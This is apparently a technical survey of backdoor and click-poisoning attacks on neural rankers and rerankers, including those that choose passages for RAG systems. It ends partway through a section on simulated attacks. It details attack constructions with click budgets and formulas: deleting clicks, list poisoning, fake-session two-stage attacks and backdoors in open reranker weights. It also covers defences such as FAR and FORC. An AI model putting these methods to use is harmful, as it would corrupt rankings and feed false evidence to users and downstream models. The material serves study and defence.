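# Backdoors and click poisoning in neural rankers and rerankers

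## How a ranking stage works and where an attacker can reach it

Backdoors and click poisoning both corrupt a learned ranker, the part of a search system that uses machine learning to order the results. An attacker who plants a backdoor trains the ranker to behave normally except when a chosen word or pattern, the trigger, appears. Click poisoning targets rankers that learn from user clicks. The attacker adds, removes or alters clicks so that the ranker learns a preference that real users do not have. Both attacks matter most when the reader sees only the first few results. That reader is now often a language model, because in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) the model writes its answer from passages that a program fetches from a collection.

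### From one question to five passages

Suppose someone asks a RAG system with a few million passages on Scottish history, "When did the Tay Bridge collapse?" A first-stage retriever quickly searches all the passages and picks perhaps a hundred, called the candidate set. A reranker then reorders them. Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *Project Greenhouse*, define a reranker as a component that takes an initial list and outputs a permutation of it to improve some measure of quality. Finally, a top-K cut passes on only the K highest-ranked passages. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, use a hundred candidates and a cut at five in their RAG experiments, and the search agents in *Rerank Before You Reason* (2026) also receive five documents per search.

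The reason for two stages is cost. Many retrievers are bi-encoders. A bi-encoder turns the question q and the passage d into separate vectors and compares them, usually by an inner product:

s(q, d) = E(q) · E(d)

Since E(d) does not depend on the question, the system can compute every passage vector in advance. For a new question, it then needs only one new vector and a fast lookup. A cross-encoder instead takes the question and passage joined into one text and outputs a single relevance score. The score is more accurate because every word of the question can interact with every word of the passage, but the system cannot compute anything before the question arrives. The network must run once per passage for each question, which is practical for a hundred passages but not for a million.

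In the table, with invented numbers, a cross-encoder reorders the candidates for the Tay Bridge question. The other 93 passages are left out.

| Passage | Place after retrieval | Reranker score | Place after reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to the present rail bridge | 1 | 0.41 | 4 |
| Opening of the Tay Road Bridge | 2 | 0.08 | 19 |
| McGonagall's poem on the disaster | 3 | 0.86 | 2 |
| Traffic on the road bridge today | 4 | 0.03 | 55 |
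| Life of the engineer Thomas Bouch | 5 | 0.37 | 5 |
| The night of 28 December 1879 | 38 | 0.97 | 1 |
| The court of inquiry | 61 | 0.79 | 3 |

The reranker moves two passages about the wrong bridge out of the top five and brings in the account of the night itself from 38th place. The collection and the retriever haven't changed, but the language model now receives different evidence. Whoever controls the reranker controls which passages the language model receives, but can choose only from the candidate set. A passage in 101st place never reaches the reranker. In *HAKARI-Bench*, a benchmark of 551 retrieval tasks, Tateno (2026) found that about 14% of relevant documents did not reach a candidate set of a hundred, partly because some questions have more relevant documents than the set can hold.

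Reranking is now a standard product. Lin and colleagues list services from Microsoft, Google Cloud, NVIDIA, Cohere, Voyage AI and Jina AI. It is also used in "deep research" agents, language models that issue many searches before they answer. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) places the reranker directly after the agent's search tool, so the agent sees only the results the reranker selects. The selection affects how often the agent answers correctly. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested an agent with BM25, a retriever based on word matching, and it answered 57% of a set of hard questions correctly. Adding a reranker raised this to 69% and reduced the number of searches the agent needed.

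### Scoring one passage, two, or a whole list

Large language models can also rerank passages. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods into three families. One family, pointwise rerankers, scores each passage separately, so a hundred candidates need a hundred calls. MonoT5, for example, takes a question and a passage and uses the probability it assigns to the word "true" as the score. Cross-encoders usually work pointwise as well.

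In pairwise reranking, the model receives two passages in one prompt and judges which is more relevant. A passage earns one point for each win and half a point for each tie, and passages are ranked by their total points. Comparing every pair among a hundred candidates would take 4,950 comparisons, so practical versions use a sorting algorithm or a sliding window to make far fewer. In listwise reranking, the model receives many numbered passages together and outputs the numbers in a new order. RankGPT does this with OpenAI's models, moving a window along the list because the whole list may not fit into one prompt. Abdallah and colleagues rate sensitivity to input order as low for pointwise methods, medium for pairwise and high for listwise.

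In a pointwise reranker, a planted passage can change only its own score. In a pairwise or listwise reranker, the passage shares a prompt with its competitors, so it might also affect how the model ranks them against each other.

### Learning from labels and from clicks

Learning to rank means fitting the scoring function to examples of what is relevant. In the classic case people supply the examples: an annotator marks a passage as relevant to a question, and the training program pairs it with a passage that is not. A common training objective for such a triple (question q, relevant passage d⁺, irrelevant passage d⁻) is

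loss = −log σ(s(q, d⁺) − s(q, d⁻)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The loss is small when the relevant passage scores well above the irrelevant one, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. The formula includes no check that the labels are correct, so if an attacker swaps d⁺ and d⁻, training pushes the weights toward scoring the irrelevant passage higher. The poisoning rate is the share of examples that the attacker has altered or added, so 500 bad triples among 100,000 is a rate of 0.5%.

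Many neural rankers are trained on the same labels. All three rerankers that Meng and colleagues tested were trained on MS MARCO, a collection annotated by Microsoft, with questions drawn from Bing search logs. Newer models add machine-written data. For the models in *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025), a language model generated about 150 million training pairs. The developers selected about 12 million of these for a second stage of training, still too many to check by hand.

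Clicks are the cheaper source, since a search company gets them for free, but a click doesn't prove that a result is relevant. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eye movements of students searching with Google and compared their clicks with the opinions of separate judges. They proposed treating clicks as comparisons. If a user clicks the third result and skips the second, the third is probably better. These preferences agreed with the judges 81% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 90% of the time. But under the same rule, a lone fake click on the fifth result creates four training preferences, one against each result above it.

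A system can learn from clicks by collecting a log and fitting a ranker to it afterwards, or by updating the ranker after every round while it serves users, which is called online learning to rank. In online learning, an early fake click may change the list that later users see, and therefore which results they can click.

### Position bias and two models of clicking

Users click high-ranked results more often partly because those results are ranked high, an effect called position bias. Joachims and colleagues showed this in an experiment, though with small numbers. Their subjects looked at the first and second results about equally often. On pages where a subject clicked exactly one of the two, the first result got 19 of 20 clicks when judges thought it was better, and five of seven when they thought the second was better. The researchers then secretly swapped the top two results for some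 subjects. When the lower result was the better one, the upper result still got 10 of 17 single clicks.

To learn relevance from clicks, then, one needs a click model: a probabilistic account of which results a user looks at and which the user clicks. Two of them underlie most of the work on click poisoning. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *CLAX*, a software library for click models, state the position-based model as a product,

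P(click on item d at position k) = θₖ × γ_d

where θₖ is the chance that the user examines position k and γ_d is the item's attractiveness, the chance that a user who examines it will click. The log records only the clicks. Examination and attractiveness both have to be inferred.

Suppose an item is shown 100 times at position five, where users look only 20% of the time (an invented figure). Four clicks give an estimated attractiveness of 4 / (0.2 × 100) = 0.2. If an attacker turns ten of the non-clicks into clicks, the estimate rises to 0.7. The same ten clicks at a position that users always examine would add only 0.1. The correction is meant to be fair to low-placed items, but it also magnifies fake clicks on them, at least where the system treats the examination probabilities as known.

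The cascade model describes a user who reads down the list and stops at the first click. An item in position k gets a click only if the user found nothing attractive above it:

P(click at position k) = γₖ × (1 − γ₁) × (1 − γ₂) × … × (1 − γₖ₋₁)

Here γₖ is the attractiveness of the item in position k. If a list has three items with attractiveness 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 from the top, they receive clicks with probability 0.5, 0.2 and 0.09, and the user clicks nothing in 21% of searches. A click at position three counts in favour of the third item and against the first two, but provides no evidence about any items below it. One forged click can therefore promote a target and demote the rivals ranked above it.

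These models only approximate real users, so a theorem or simulation that assumes one is exact for the model but approximate for users. Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, perturbed the rankings of a major search engine and found that the cascade model was the best of the explanations they tested for the early positions. But users do not always behave as it assumes. *Cascading Bandits* (2015), which builds a learning algorithm on the model, notes that it cannot account for a user who clicks twice. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) reports customers who contacted several sellers, gave up before the end of the list without contacting anyone, or scrolled back up. Correcting for position bias does not reliably help either. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank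 Meets Reality*, point out that in the original experiments on a large click log from the Chinese search engine Baidu, none of four correction methods beat a naive method that ignored the bias.

### Where an attacker can get in

An attacker can reach a ranking stage through published weights, training labels, click logs or the passages themselves.

Most teams build a reranker from a third party's open-weight model, one whose trained parameters can be downloaded, and Lin and colleagues call this the dominant approach. An attacker can train a backdoor into such a model and publish it, and anyone who builds on it may inherit the backdoor. An attacker can also study the weights of a model that has no backdoor. Yang and colleagues call the setting white-box when the attacker knows the reranker's parameters, and they consider it realistic because rerankers are often small and public. In their black-box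 setting, the attacker knows none of the system's models and can only plant documents.

Anyone who can contribute to a dataset, or tamper with it before training, can poison its labels. Poisoning a click log takes even less access, because anyone who uses a search engine adds to its log. Threat models for click attacks vary, however. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback*, motivate their work with malicious users, but the attacker they analyze sees each list and the genuine clicks on it, and can change those clicks before the ranker receives them. A crowd of fake accounts would have much less power than this attacker. Passages are also exposed, since almost anybody can add one to a collection built from Wikipedia or online forums.

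These openings lead to three kinds of attack that are easy to confuse. A backdoor is stored in the ranker's weights and changes its behavior only when a trigger is present. Click poisoning also alters the weights, or the system's running estimates, but it usually needs no trigger. It shifts an item's standing, or the results for a query, for everyone until honest clicks or retraining undo the change. The third kind leaves the ranker unchanged and manipulates the text it ranks. In *Order-Disorder*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) trained a copy of a target ranker using only its output lists, then used the copy to find short snippets that lift an irrelevant passage in the target's ranking. They call the snippets "triggers", although nobody had trained the target to respond to them. Replacing the ranker with a clean copy would remove the effect of a backdoor or of poisoned clicks, but a passage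 written to fool the unmodified ranker would still fool it.

### Measuring quality and damage

Ranking quality has a few standard measures. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over queries, of one divided by the position of the first relevant result. If the first relevant results for three queries are at positions 1, 2 and 10, MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.53. Recall at K is the share of all relevant passages that appear among the first K. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) adds up the results' relevance grades, with less weight for lower positions, and divides by the total that a perfect ordering would get. It is written nDCG@10 when it covers ten results. Higher is better for all of these measures. Because they are averages over ordinary queries, a ranker with a backdoor can match a clean one on every measure if the trigger is rare.

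Damage is harder to standardise. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker meets the stated goal, and the goal differs from study to study. It may be a planted passage in the top ten, or a false sentence in the final answer. A simple chain connects the two:

P(false answer through a planted passage) = P(it enters the candidate set) × P(it survives the top-K cut, given that it entered) × P(the language model adopts it, given that it survived)

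Yang and colleagues make nearly the same division, with one condition for retrieval and reranking together and another for generation. Each factor is conditional on the one before, so the product holds even if the steps are not independent. However, all three factors must describe the same passage in the same system. A passage stuffed with the words of the question may do very well in retrieval and badly in reranking, since even an uncompromised reranker filters out many planted texts. The last factor also depends on which other passages the language model receives, because the model may respond differently to a false passage alongside four true ones than to the false passage alone.

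Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planted passage enters the candidate set 80% of the time, survives the reranker's cut in 25% of those cases, and causes the language model to give a false answer in half of the cases where it survives. The chance of a false answer is then 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.10. A backdoor that raises the survival rate to 95% raises that chance to 0.38. If the passage entered the candidate set only 5% of the time, the same backdoor would produce a false answer in only 2.4% of cases. A study that places the planted passage in the candidate set before running the reranker measures only the survival rate, so it could accurately report a 95% success rate in both situations.

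## What theorems say about fake clicks

Researchers have proved how many clicks an attacker must falsify to take control of some rankers that learn while they serve users. These rankers keep a running click rate for each item, update it after every user, and contain no neural network. The proofs therefore apply directly to a shop or search engine that orders a fixed set of results by clicks, and only by analogy to a cross-encoder trained on a click log.

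### Ranking as a bandit problem

The proofs treat online ranking as a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates and has to spend some plays finding out which pays best. In ranking, the machines are L items and the plays are T rounds. In each round, the system shows one user a list of K items and records the clicks.

An algorithm's regret is the expected number of clicks it loses by not showing the best list in every round. If regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, the algorithm never stops making mistakes. Good algorithms keep regret on the order of log T (natural logarithms throughout).

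Many of them do this with upper confidence bounds (UCB). In each round, the algorithm computes an index for every item a:

U(a) = r(a) + √(α log t / N(a))

Here r(a) is the item's recorded click rate, N(a) is the number of times users have examined it, t is the current round, and α controls how much the algorithm explores. The algorithm lists the K items with the highest indexes. A new item has a large bonus (the second term), so the algorithm tries it. As users examine the item, the bonus shrinks and its position depends more on its recorded click rate. If the algorithm then stops showing the item, the bonus slowly grows again because log t keeps increasing, so a UCB ranker never permanently excludes an item. CascadeUCB1 is the version for the cascade model of clicking. PBM-UCB, for the position-based model, estimates the number of examinations from the positions in which the item appeared.

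### What counts as a successful attack

Zuo and colleagues call an attack successful if the ranker recommends the target item in T − o(T) of the T rounds while the attacker alters only o(T) clicks in total. Here o(T) stands for any quantity that becomes a vanishing share of T as T grows. Over many rounds, a successful attack therefore gets the target recommended almost every time, even though the attacker rarely alters a click.

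In this definition, the target can appear anywhere in the list of K items. In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models*, Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023) require the target to be ranked first and the fake clicks to be possible under the click model. In the cascade model, for example, users stop at the first click, so two clicks in one round would reveal that clicks had been faked.

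Both definitions concern rates of growth, not amounts. An attack that needs 50 million times log T clicks would qualify, although few systems would run long enough for it to be worthwhile. The constants in front of log T therefore matter as much as the logarithm.

### Two items and one slot

Suppose a page has one slot and two candidates. Users click the target 20% of the time and its rival 50% of the time. Let α be 2.25, which matches the UCB algorithm that Zuo and colleagues analyze. Without fake clicks, the algorithm soon shows the rival almost every time.

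The obvious attack is to click on the target. Suppose the attacker fakes a click on each of the target's first 1,000 showings and then stops. After n further showings to real users, the target's recorded click rate is (1,000 + 0.2n) / (1,000 + n), which falls to 50% when n is about 1,667. The rival regains its place by then at the latest, because the false rate caused the target to be shown to real users, whose behavior corrected it.

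Suppressing the rival works much better. Let the attacker delete four of every five clicks on it, so that its recorded rate is 10%, and leave the target's 20% alone. The algorithm now shows the rival only when the rival's bonus makes up the difference of at least 0.1:

1.5 × √(log t / N) > 0.1, which means N < 225 log t

Once the rival has been shown that many times, it is not shown again until log t has grown enough. Until then, it cannot earn the clicks that would restore its rate. In *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (2020), Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues also point out that UCB recovers quickly from overrating an item but may never recover from underrating one.

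The table gives the ceiling on the rival's showings, ignoring chance variation, and the clicks the attacker deletes if the ceiling is reached.

| Rounds (T) | Showings of the rival | Clicks deleted | Deleted clicks as a share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,072 | 829 | 8.3% |
| 1 million | 3,108 | 1,243 | 0.12% |
| 1 billion | 4,663 | 1,865 | 0.0002% |

Traffic grows by a factor of 100,000 from the first row to the last, while the amount of manipulation needed little more than doubles. The attacker has to act only when the rival appears. A UCB algorithm is efficient because it shows an apparently inferior item only about log T times, which also limits how often the attacker has to act.

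### Rewriting real users' clicks

In the example, the attacker somehow knew both click rates. Zuo and colleagues do not assume this, but their attacker sees every list and every genuine click before the ranker does. They start from an attack that Kwang-Sung Jun and colleagues published in 2018 for ordinary bandits. After each showing of a rival, that attacker subtracts just enough from the reward to satisfy

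rival's recorded rate ≤ target's recorded rate − 2β − Δ₀

where β is a margin of error that shrinks as the target gets more showings, and Δ₀ is a gap the attacker chooses.

This works if a reward can be any number, but a click is either 0 or 1. The formula may require removing 0.4 of a click, in which case rounding up is wasteful and doing nothing may leave the rival's rate too high. It may also require removing more than one click, for instance when several users in a row have ignored the target and its own rate has dropped. That is impossible, but the older proof requires the inequality to hold in every round.

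Zuo and colleagues solve this with what they call conservative estimation. For each rival, the attacker remembers the last threshold that the rival's rate satisfied. If deleting the latest click (or doing nothing) is enough to meet the current threshold, the attacker does that and stores the new threshold. Otherwise the attacker falls back on the stored one. The rival met the stored threshold at its previous showing and has gained at most one click since, so deleting at most that click is always enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, for a δ that the attacker sets, the algorithm then chooses the target in at least

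T − (L − 1) × (1 + (3 / Δ₀²) log T)

rounds. For large T, the cost is at most of the order of log T times the sum of (Δₐ + Δ₀) / Δ₀² over all rivals, where Δₐ is the true difference in click rate between rival a and the target. With Δ₀ = 0.1 and a million rounds, the two-item example gives the rival at most about 4,100 showings. This is more than the table's 3,108 because the proof uses 300 where the exact calculation gives 225.

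The guarantee is much weaker for a target that people rarely click. A recorded click rate cannot go below zero, so the gap Δ₀ cannot usefully exceed the target's own click rate. If that rate is 1%, the ceiling on showings of a completely suppressed rival is 22,500 log T, or about 311,000 in a million rounds. With four such rivals, the ceilings add up to more than the million rounds, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

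When a list has K slots, the attacker also needs items to fill the other K − 1. The attacker picks these at random, leaves their clicks and the target's unchanged, and suppresses clicks on all other items until the K favored items fill the list. Zuo and colleagues prove that this works against PBM-UCB. The amount of click manipulation grows with 1/κ², where κ is the chance that a user examines the last position. If users examine it 20% of the time, 1/κ² is 25.

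In the cascade model, deleting a click makes it look as if the user read the whole list and rejected every item, including the target if it was below the deleted click. So when the attacker deletes a click, they also add one to the first favored item below it, if there is one. The proof is also harder, because a cascade ranker can recommend an item many times without any user getting far enough to examine it. Zuo and colleagues therefore derive the number of recommendations from a known bound on CascadeUCB1's regret.

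Their last attack does not depend on the ranker's algorithm. When a real user clicks an item outside the favored set, the attacker deletes the click with a probability high enough to push the item's apparent click rate below the target's. For the rival at 50% and the target at 20%, that probability must be at least (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 60%. Any algorithm that recommends inferior items only about log T times will then recommend the target in all but about log T rounds, because the items outside the favored set now look inferior. A better learning algorithm is therefore no safer. The attacker still alters on the order of log T clicks, but with a larger constant than for the attacks tailored to one algorithm.

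Zuo and colleagues tested their attacks in simulations. One set of experiments took click probabilities for 100 items from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, and ran for 100,000 rounds with ten slots. They compared their attack on PBM-UCB with a cruder one that uses the same favored set but deletes every click outside it. Both promoted the target about equally often, but the new attack altered 40% fewer clicks. Against CascadeUCB1, it altered less than half as many as the cruder attack. A third attack, which suppressed everything except the target, failed even though the number of clicks it altered grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Nobody has proved a minimum number of altered clicks for such attacks, so attacks that need fewer may exist.

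### Changing the list, or attacking early and stopping

Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who changes the ranker's list before users see it but doesn't alter their clicks. They call this list poisoning and suggest that malware in a browser extension could do it. The ranker then treats the users' clicks as responses to its original list.

Suppose a page has five slots. The attacker first adds nine items to the catalogue, all less attractive than anything already there. Four are companions for the target, and the other five, which are even less attractive, are replacements, one for each slot. Whenever the ranker lists an item that is neither the target nor a companion, the attacker swaps in that slot's replacement. Users ignore the replacement, and the ranker records the lack of interest against the item it had listed. The target soon looks like the best item to the ranker, and the companions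 like the next best. Every click is genuine, so the feedback always fits the click model, even if the attacker doesn't know which model applies.

This attack defeats any "no-regret" ranker, one that shows the best list, in the right order, in all but o(T) rounds. The attacker changes at most K × R(T) / Δ clicks, where R(T) is the ranker's regret and Δ is the smallest loss from a list that contains any other item. Here too, a ranker that learns faster can be attacked with fewer changed clicks. CascadeUCB1 needs a separate proof, because in the cascade model the order of the best K items does not affect the chance of a click, so a ranker can have low regret without putting the best one first. In that proof, each competing item can take first place in up to 3 + 81 log(T) / gap² rounds. If every gap were 0.1, that would be about 112,000 rounds per item out of a million. With 50 items and five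 slots, the total would exceed a million, so the bound would guarantee nothing. But the attack succeeded in simulations of that size, so the proof greatly overstates the difficulty, at least for the click rates drawn in those simulations.

Wang and colleagues also designed a click attack called "attack-then-quit". For an opening period, the attacker records a click on the target whenever it appears and no click on anything else, then stops. This works on two rankers, BatchRank and TopRank, because their ranking decisions are permanent. BatchRank explores all items in one batch and splits the batch when the evidence shows that some items are better than the rest. The better group then always ranks above the other. TopRank draws a permanent arrow from one item to another once it has enough evidence that the second is better. If the false clicks last until the split or the arrows are in place,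 the target stays on top. For BatchRank, 16 × L × log T rounds are enough, which is about 11,000 rounds when there are L = 50 items and T = 1 million rounds in total. For TopRank, the period is of order (L/K) log T.

Wang and colleagues tried two simple, short attacks on UCB rankers, which revise their estimates continually. One attack deleted all clicks on other items and the other clicked on the target, each for 2,000 rounds. Neither kept the target on top in CascadeUCB1, PBM-UCB or a third UCB ranker, probably because the attacks were too short. With 50 items and five slots, 2,000 rounds give each item about 200 showings on average. In the version of CascadeUCB1 they used, an item with 200 showings and no clicks still has a bonus of about 0.58, more than enough for the algorithm to try it again.

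### Attackers who see only their own sessions

A longer, two-stage attack does work on UCB rankers, and the attacker doesn't need to see anyone else's clicks. In *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank*, Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir (2025) imagine a group of people who all use a system when it has just started to learn. They suggest the group might even have good motives, such as promoting socially useful content that few people click.

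For the cascade model, the attack begins with

C₁ = L × ⌈α log T / (K w²)⌉

rounds in which nobody clicks anything (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up). The number w has to be lower than 1/K and lower than the true click rate of every item the group wants on the list. Because a user who clicks nothing has, in this model, examined the whole list, the ranker works through all L items in turn and lowers its estimate of each. By the end, every item's index is at or below w. In the second stage, the group clicks the first item on its chosen list whenever it appears, and nothing else, until that item's recorded rate is high enough. Then it does the same for the second item, and so on. All the chosen items end above w and all the others stay below it.

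After the group stops, real users click the chosen items at rates above w, which keeps their indexes above w. The other items are not shown, and C₁ is long enough to keep their indexes below w until round T, even as log t grows. With probability at least 1 − K/T, every target appears in all but about log T rounds, and if the chosen list contains any item that does not belong there, regret grows in proportion to T.

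In the two-item example with w = 0.19 and a million rounds, the formulas give 1,724 rounds without clicks and 205 rounds of clicking on the target, for a total of 1,929. With a billion rounds, the total rises to 2,890.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues simulated 500,000 rounds with three slots and ten films from MovieLens. The table shows their results for CascadeUCB1.

| Attack | Manipulations | Regret (clicks lost) |
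|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,233 |
| Attack-then-quit, adapted to the cascade model | 11,265 | 15,090 |
| Zuo and colleagues' attack | 2,927 | 145,700 |
| Two-stage attack without observation | 11,265 | 147,300 |

The attack without observation did as much damage as the one that reads every genuine click, but needed nearly four times as many manipulations. Attack-then-quit did much less damage with the same budget, probably because it clicks on a target from the start. Each such click gives the ranker no evidence about the items below, so their indexes stay high. The two-stage attack avoids this by starting with a stage without clicks. It also worked in simulation on two rankers for which there is no proof, CascadeKL-UCB and TS-Cascade.

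Ten films is a very small catalogue, and the length of the first stage depends on L/w². For a catalogue of 1,000 items with ten slots, targets that people click 1% of the time and α = 1.5, the formula requires more than 20 million rounds without clicks when T is a million, so the attack would outlast the run. The first stage falls to about 3% of the rounds only when T reaches a billion. The ranker would also do poorly on such a catalogue. After a million rounds, users would have examined each item at most 10,000 times on average, and the bonus would still be about 0.045, several times the targets' click rate. The theorems therefore describe small sets of items with high click rates, or extremely long runs.

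### Adding sessions is harder than deleting clicks

The attackers in these proofs have very different powers.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker sees or must know | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | Real users' clicks | Every list and every genuine click | Throughout |
| Wang and colleagues, list poisoning | The list that users see | Every list, and which planted items are duller | Throughout |
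| Wang and colleagues, attack-then-quit | All clicks in an opening period | The lists in that period, and how long it must last | At the start |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | All clicks in an opening period | Their own lists, T, α and a lower limit on the targets' click rates | At the start |

To delete a real user's click, an attacker needs access to the user's device, the connection or the logging system. An attacker who controls the logging system may have more direct ways to change a ranking. List poisoning would need malware on every user's device, since in the proof the attacker alters the list whenever an unwanted item appears. Wang and colleagues mention click farms, businesses that sell fake clicks, as a practical form of click poisoning, but a click farm can only add its own sessions and cannot remove anyone else's clicks.

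Suppressing a rival takes more manipulations when the attacker can only add sessions and cannot delete clicks. Suppose real users have seen the rival 100 times and clicked it 50 times. An attacker who can delete clicks lowers its click rate to 10% by removing 40. An attacker who can only add sessions needs 400 in which a fake user sees the rival and does not click, since 50 / 500 = 10%. That is ten times as many manipulations, and four fake views for every real one.

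Timing matters for the same reason. There are no genuine clicks to dilute at the start, so the attacks that need only fake sessions all begin in the first round. If real users had already seen the rival 100,000 times and clicked it 50,000 times, an attacker would need 150,000 fake sessions to bring its click rate down to the target's 20%. An attacker who could delete every new click would need to do so over 150,000 further showings, removing about 75,000 clicks. The number of fake sessions or deleted clicks needed therefore grows in proportion to the amount of genuine history, not its logarithm. A system that gives old clicks less weight would be easier to attack late, as would one that has just added a new group of products.

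Attack-then-quit and the two-stage attack also require the attacker to control every session in the opening period, and the proofs do not cover a mix of real and fake users. All of these results assume that click rates never change, that users follow the click model, and that nobody filters suspicious traffic. The last assumption is generous to the attacker, since the attacks involve odd behavior, such as thousands of consecutive visitors who click nothing.

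Golrezaei and colleagues prove that UCB can fail against an attacker who only adds sessions. Some of the T customers are fake, and the platform cannot tell which. The example has two products, with click rates of 100% and 50%, and customers who look only at the first position. In the first 2 log² T rounds, fake users click nothing. In the next 2 log² T rounds, they click the worse product when it is on top and never click the better one. UCB then puts the worse product first for nearly everyone who follows, and loses half the available clicks. With a million customers, the attack needs 764 fake ones. Five years later, Chattopadhyay and colleagues worked out this two-stage attack for longer lists.

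### Rankers built to tolerate fake users

Golrezaei and colleagues also designed two rankers with guarantees against fake users. They drew on a method that Thodoris Lykouris and colleagues published in 2018 for ordinary bandits with some corrupted rewards. That method does not carry over directly because it would treat every possible ordering as a separate option, and ten products have more than 3.6 million orderings. It also eliminates poor options, whereas a shop has to give every product a position.

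The first ranker, Fake-Aware Ranking (FAR), has to know F, the number of fake users, or an upper limit on it. It compares products in pairs, and concludes that product j is better than product i only when

r(i) + m(i) + F/N(i) ≤ r(j) − m(j) − F/N(j)

where r is the recorded click rate, N is the number of observations and m is the usual margin for chance. The extra term F/N is the most that F fake users can shift a rate that rests on N observations. With high probability, then, the ranker never draws a false conclusion, whatever the fake users do. Among products not yet proved worse than another, FAR gives the best place to the one with the fewest observations. This counters suppression directly, because a product that fake users have ignored keeps getting shown until the evidence is strong enough.

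With the number of products and the gaps between their click rates fixed, FAR's regret is of the order of F + log T. For the two products with click rates of 50% and 20%, a million customers and 764 fakes, the full formula limits the loss to at most about 7,100 clicks. A ranker stuck on the wrong product would lose about 300,000.

The second ranker, Fake-Oblivious Ranking with Cross-Learning (FORC), doesn't need F as an input. It runs about log₂ T learners in parallel and assigns each customer to one of them at random. The first gets about half of the customers, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. The fifteenth gets only one customer in 32,768, so if there are 20,000 fake users, it receives fewer than one of them on average. The learners with few customers are slow but reliable, so FORC copies their conclusions to the faster ones. If a copied conclusion contradicts a faster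 learner's own, FORC discards the faster learner's results. It also passes observations from the faster learners to the slower ones, with a small weight, to speed them up. Regret is of the order of F × log T, again for a fixed set of products, which is a factor of log T worse than the guarantee when F is known.

Both guarantees are useful only if fake users are rare. If they are a fixed share of the traffic, F and the regret bounds both grow in proportion to T. Adding products makes this worse, because FAR's bound contains a term of 8F for each pair of products. Ten products form 45 pairs, so the bound exceeds the total number of customers once more than about one customer in 360 is fake. Golrezaei and colleagues also assume that the platform can see how far down the list each customer read.

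Rankers may do better than their bounds guarantee. Golrezaei and colleagues simulated two million customers, ten products and about 20,000 fake users, which is 1% of the traffic and too many for FAR's bound to be informative. The fakes tried to promote the sixth and seventh best products into a list of four. Each arriving customer had a three in four chance of being fake until the fakes ran out. CascadeUCB1 quickly settled on a list that included the promoted products, and its regret kept growing in proportion to the number of customers. FAR and FORC lost more clicks at first but eventually found the right order. FORC did better than FAR, although only FAR was given the number of fakes. Both ran with narrower safety margins than the proofs require, and Golrezaei and colleagues report that narrowing FAR's margin makes it more likely to settle on a wrong order.

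## Simulated attacks on rankers trained from clicks

The rankers in the theorems keep a separate click rate for each item. Most learned rankers instead compute a score from features of the query and the document, such as how many words they share. A click changes the weights of that scoring function, so it can also reorder the results for other queries. Evidence about fake clicks on these rankers comes mainly from simulations.

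### Building users and attackers from labels

A simulation starts from a dataset in which annotators have graded documents for each query, usually from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (perfect). A program draws a query, the current ranker orders its documents, and a click model uses the grades to choose which results the simulated user clicks. The ranker learns only from the clicks. Researchers use the grades on a separate set of queries to measure its quality, usually as nDCG@10. To simulate an attack, they change the click rule for some of the users.

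The table shows the rules used in *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods* (Wang and Zuccon, 2023) for datasets with five grades. Each figure is the chance that a user who reaches a result clicks it.

| Simulated user | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 20% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Navigational | 5% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 95% |
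| Informational | 40% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Attacker | 100% | 80% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

Users read from the top and may stop after a click. A navigational user, who wants one good page, has a 90% chance of stopping after clicking a grade 4 result, and an informational user has a 50% chance. Attackers and perfect users always read the whole list.

This design allows researchers to repeat an attack under identical conditions and measure the damage exactly, but it omits much of what would determine whether a real attack succeeds. All honest users in a run typically follow one formula, nobody filters suspicious traffic, and fake accounts cost nothing. The attackers click according to the annotators' grades, which a real attacker would have to guess. Each query comes with a fixed set of documents, so there is no first-stage retriever, and the ranker reads numerical features instead of text.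 The ranker is usually a linear function or a very small neural network, far simpler than a cross-encoder.

In most of these simulations, the attackers try to make the results worse for everyone, whereas a person who pays for fake clicks more likely wants one particular page to rise. The size of the drop in nDCG therefore doesn't show whether the same attackers could have promoted a page of their choice.

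### Ten clients and one shared ranker

Wang and Zuccon studied federated online learning to rank, in which each participant (a client) trains a copy of the ranker on its own searches and clicks and sends only the updated weights to a central server. The server averages the weights and returns the result to every client as its new ranker. Hospitals might use such a system to build a search tool for patient records without sharing the records with each other. This privacy also protects attackers, because the server never receives the clicks behind an update.

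The simulated federation had ten clients, one to four of them malicious. Each client trained on five searches per round, and a run lasted 10,000 rounds, or 500,000 searches in all. Wang and Zuccon used four public datasets. The smallest, MQ2007, has 1,700 queries and only three relevance grades. The others come from commercial search engines: MSLR-WEB10k from Microsoft (10,000 queries), one from Yahoo (29,900) and Istella-S (33,018). They tested a linear ranker and a neural one with 64 hidden units, which gave similar results.

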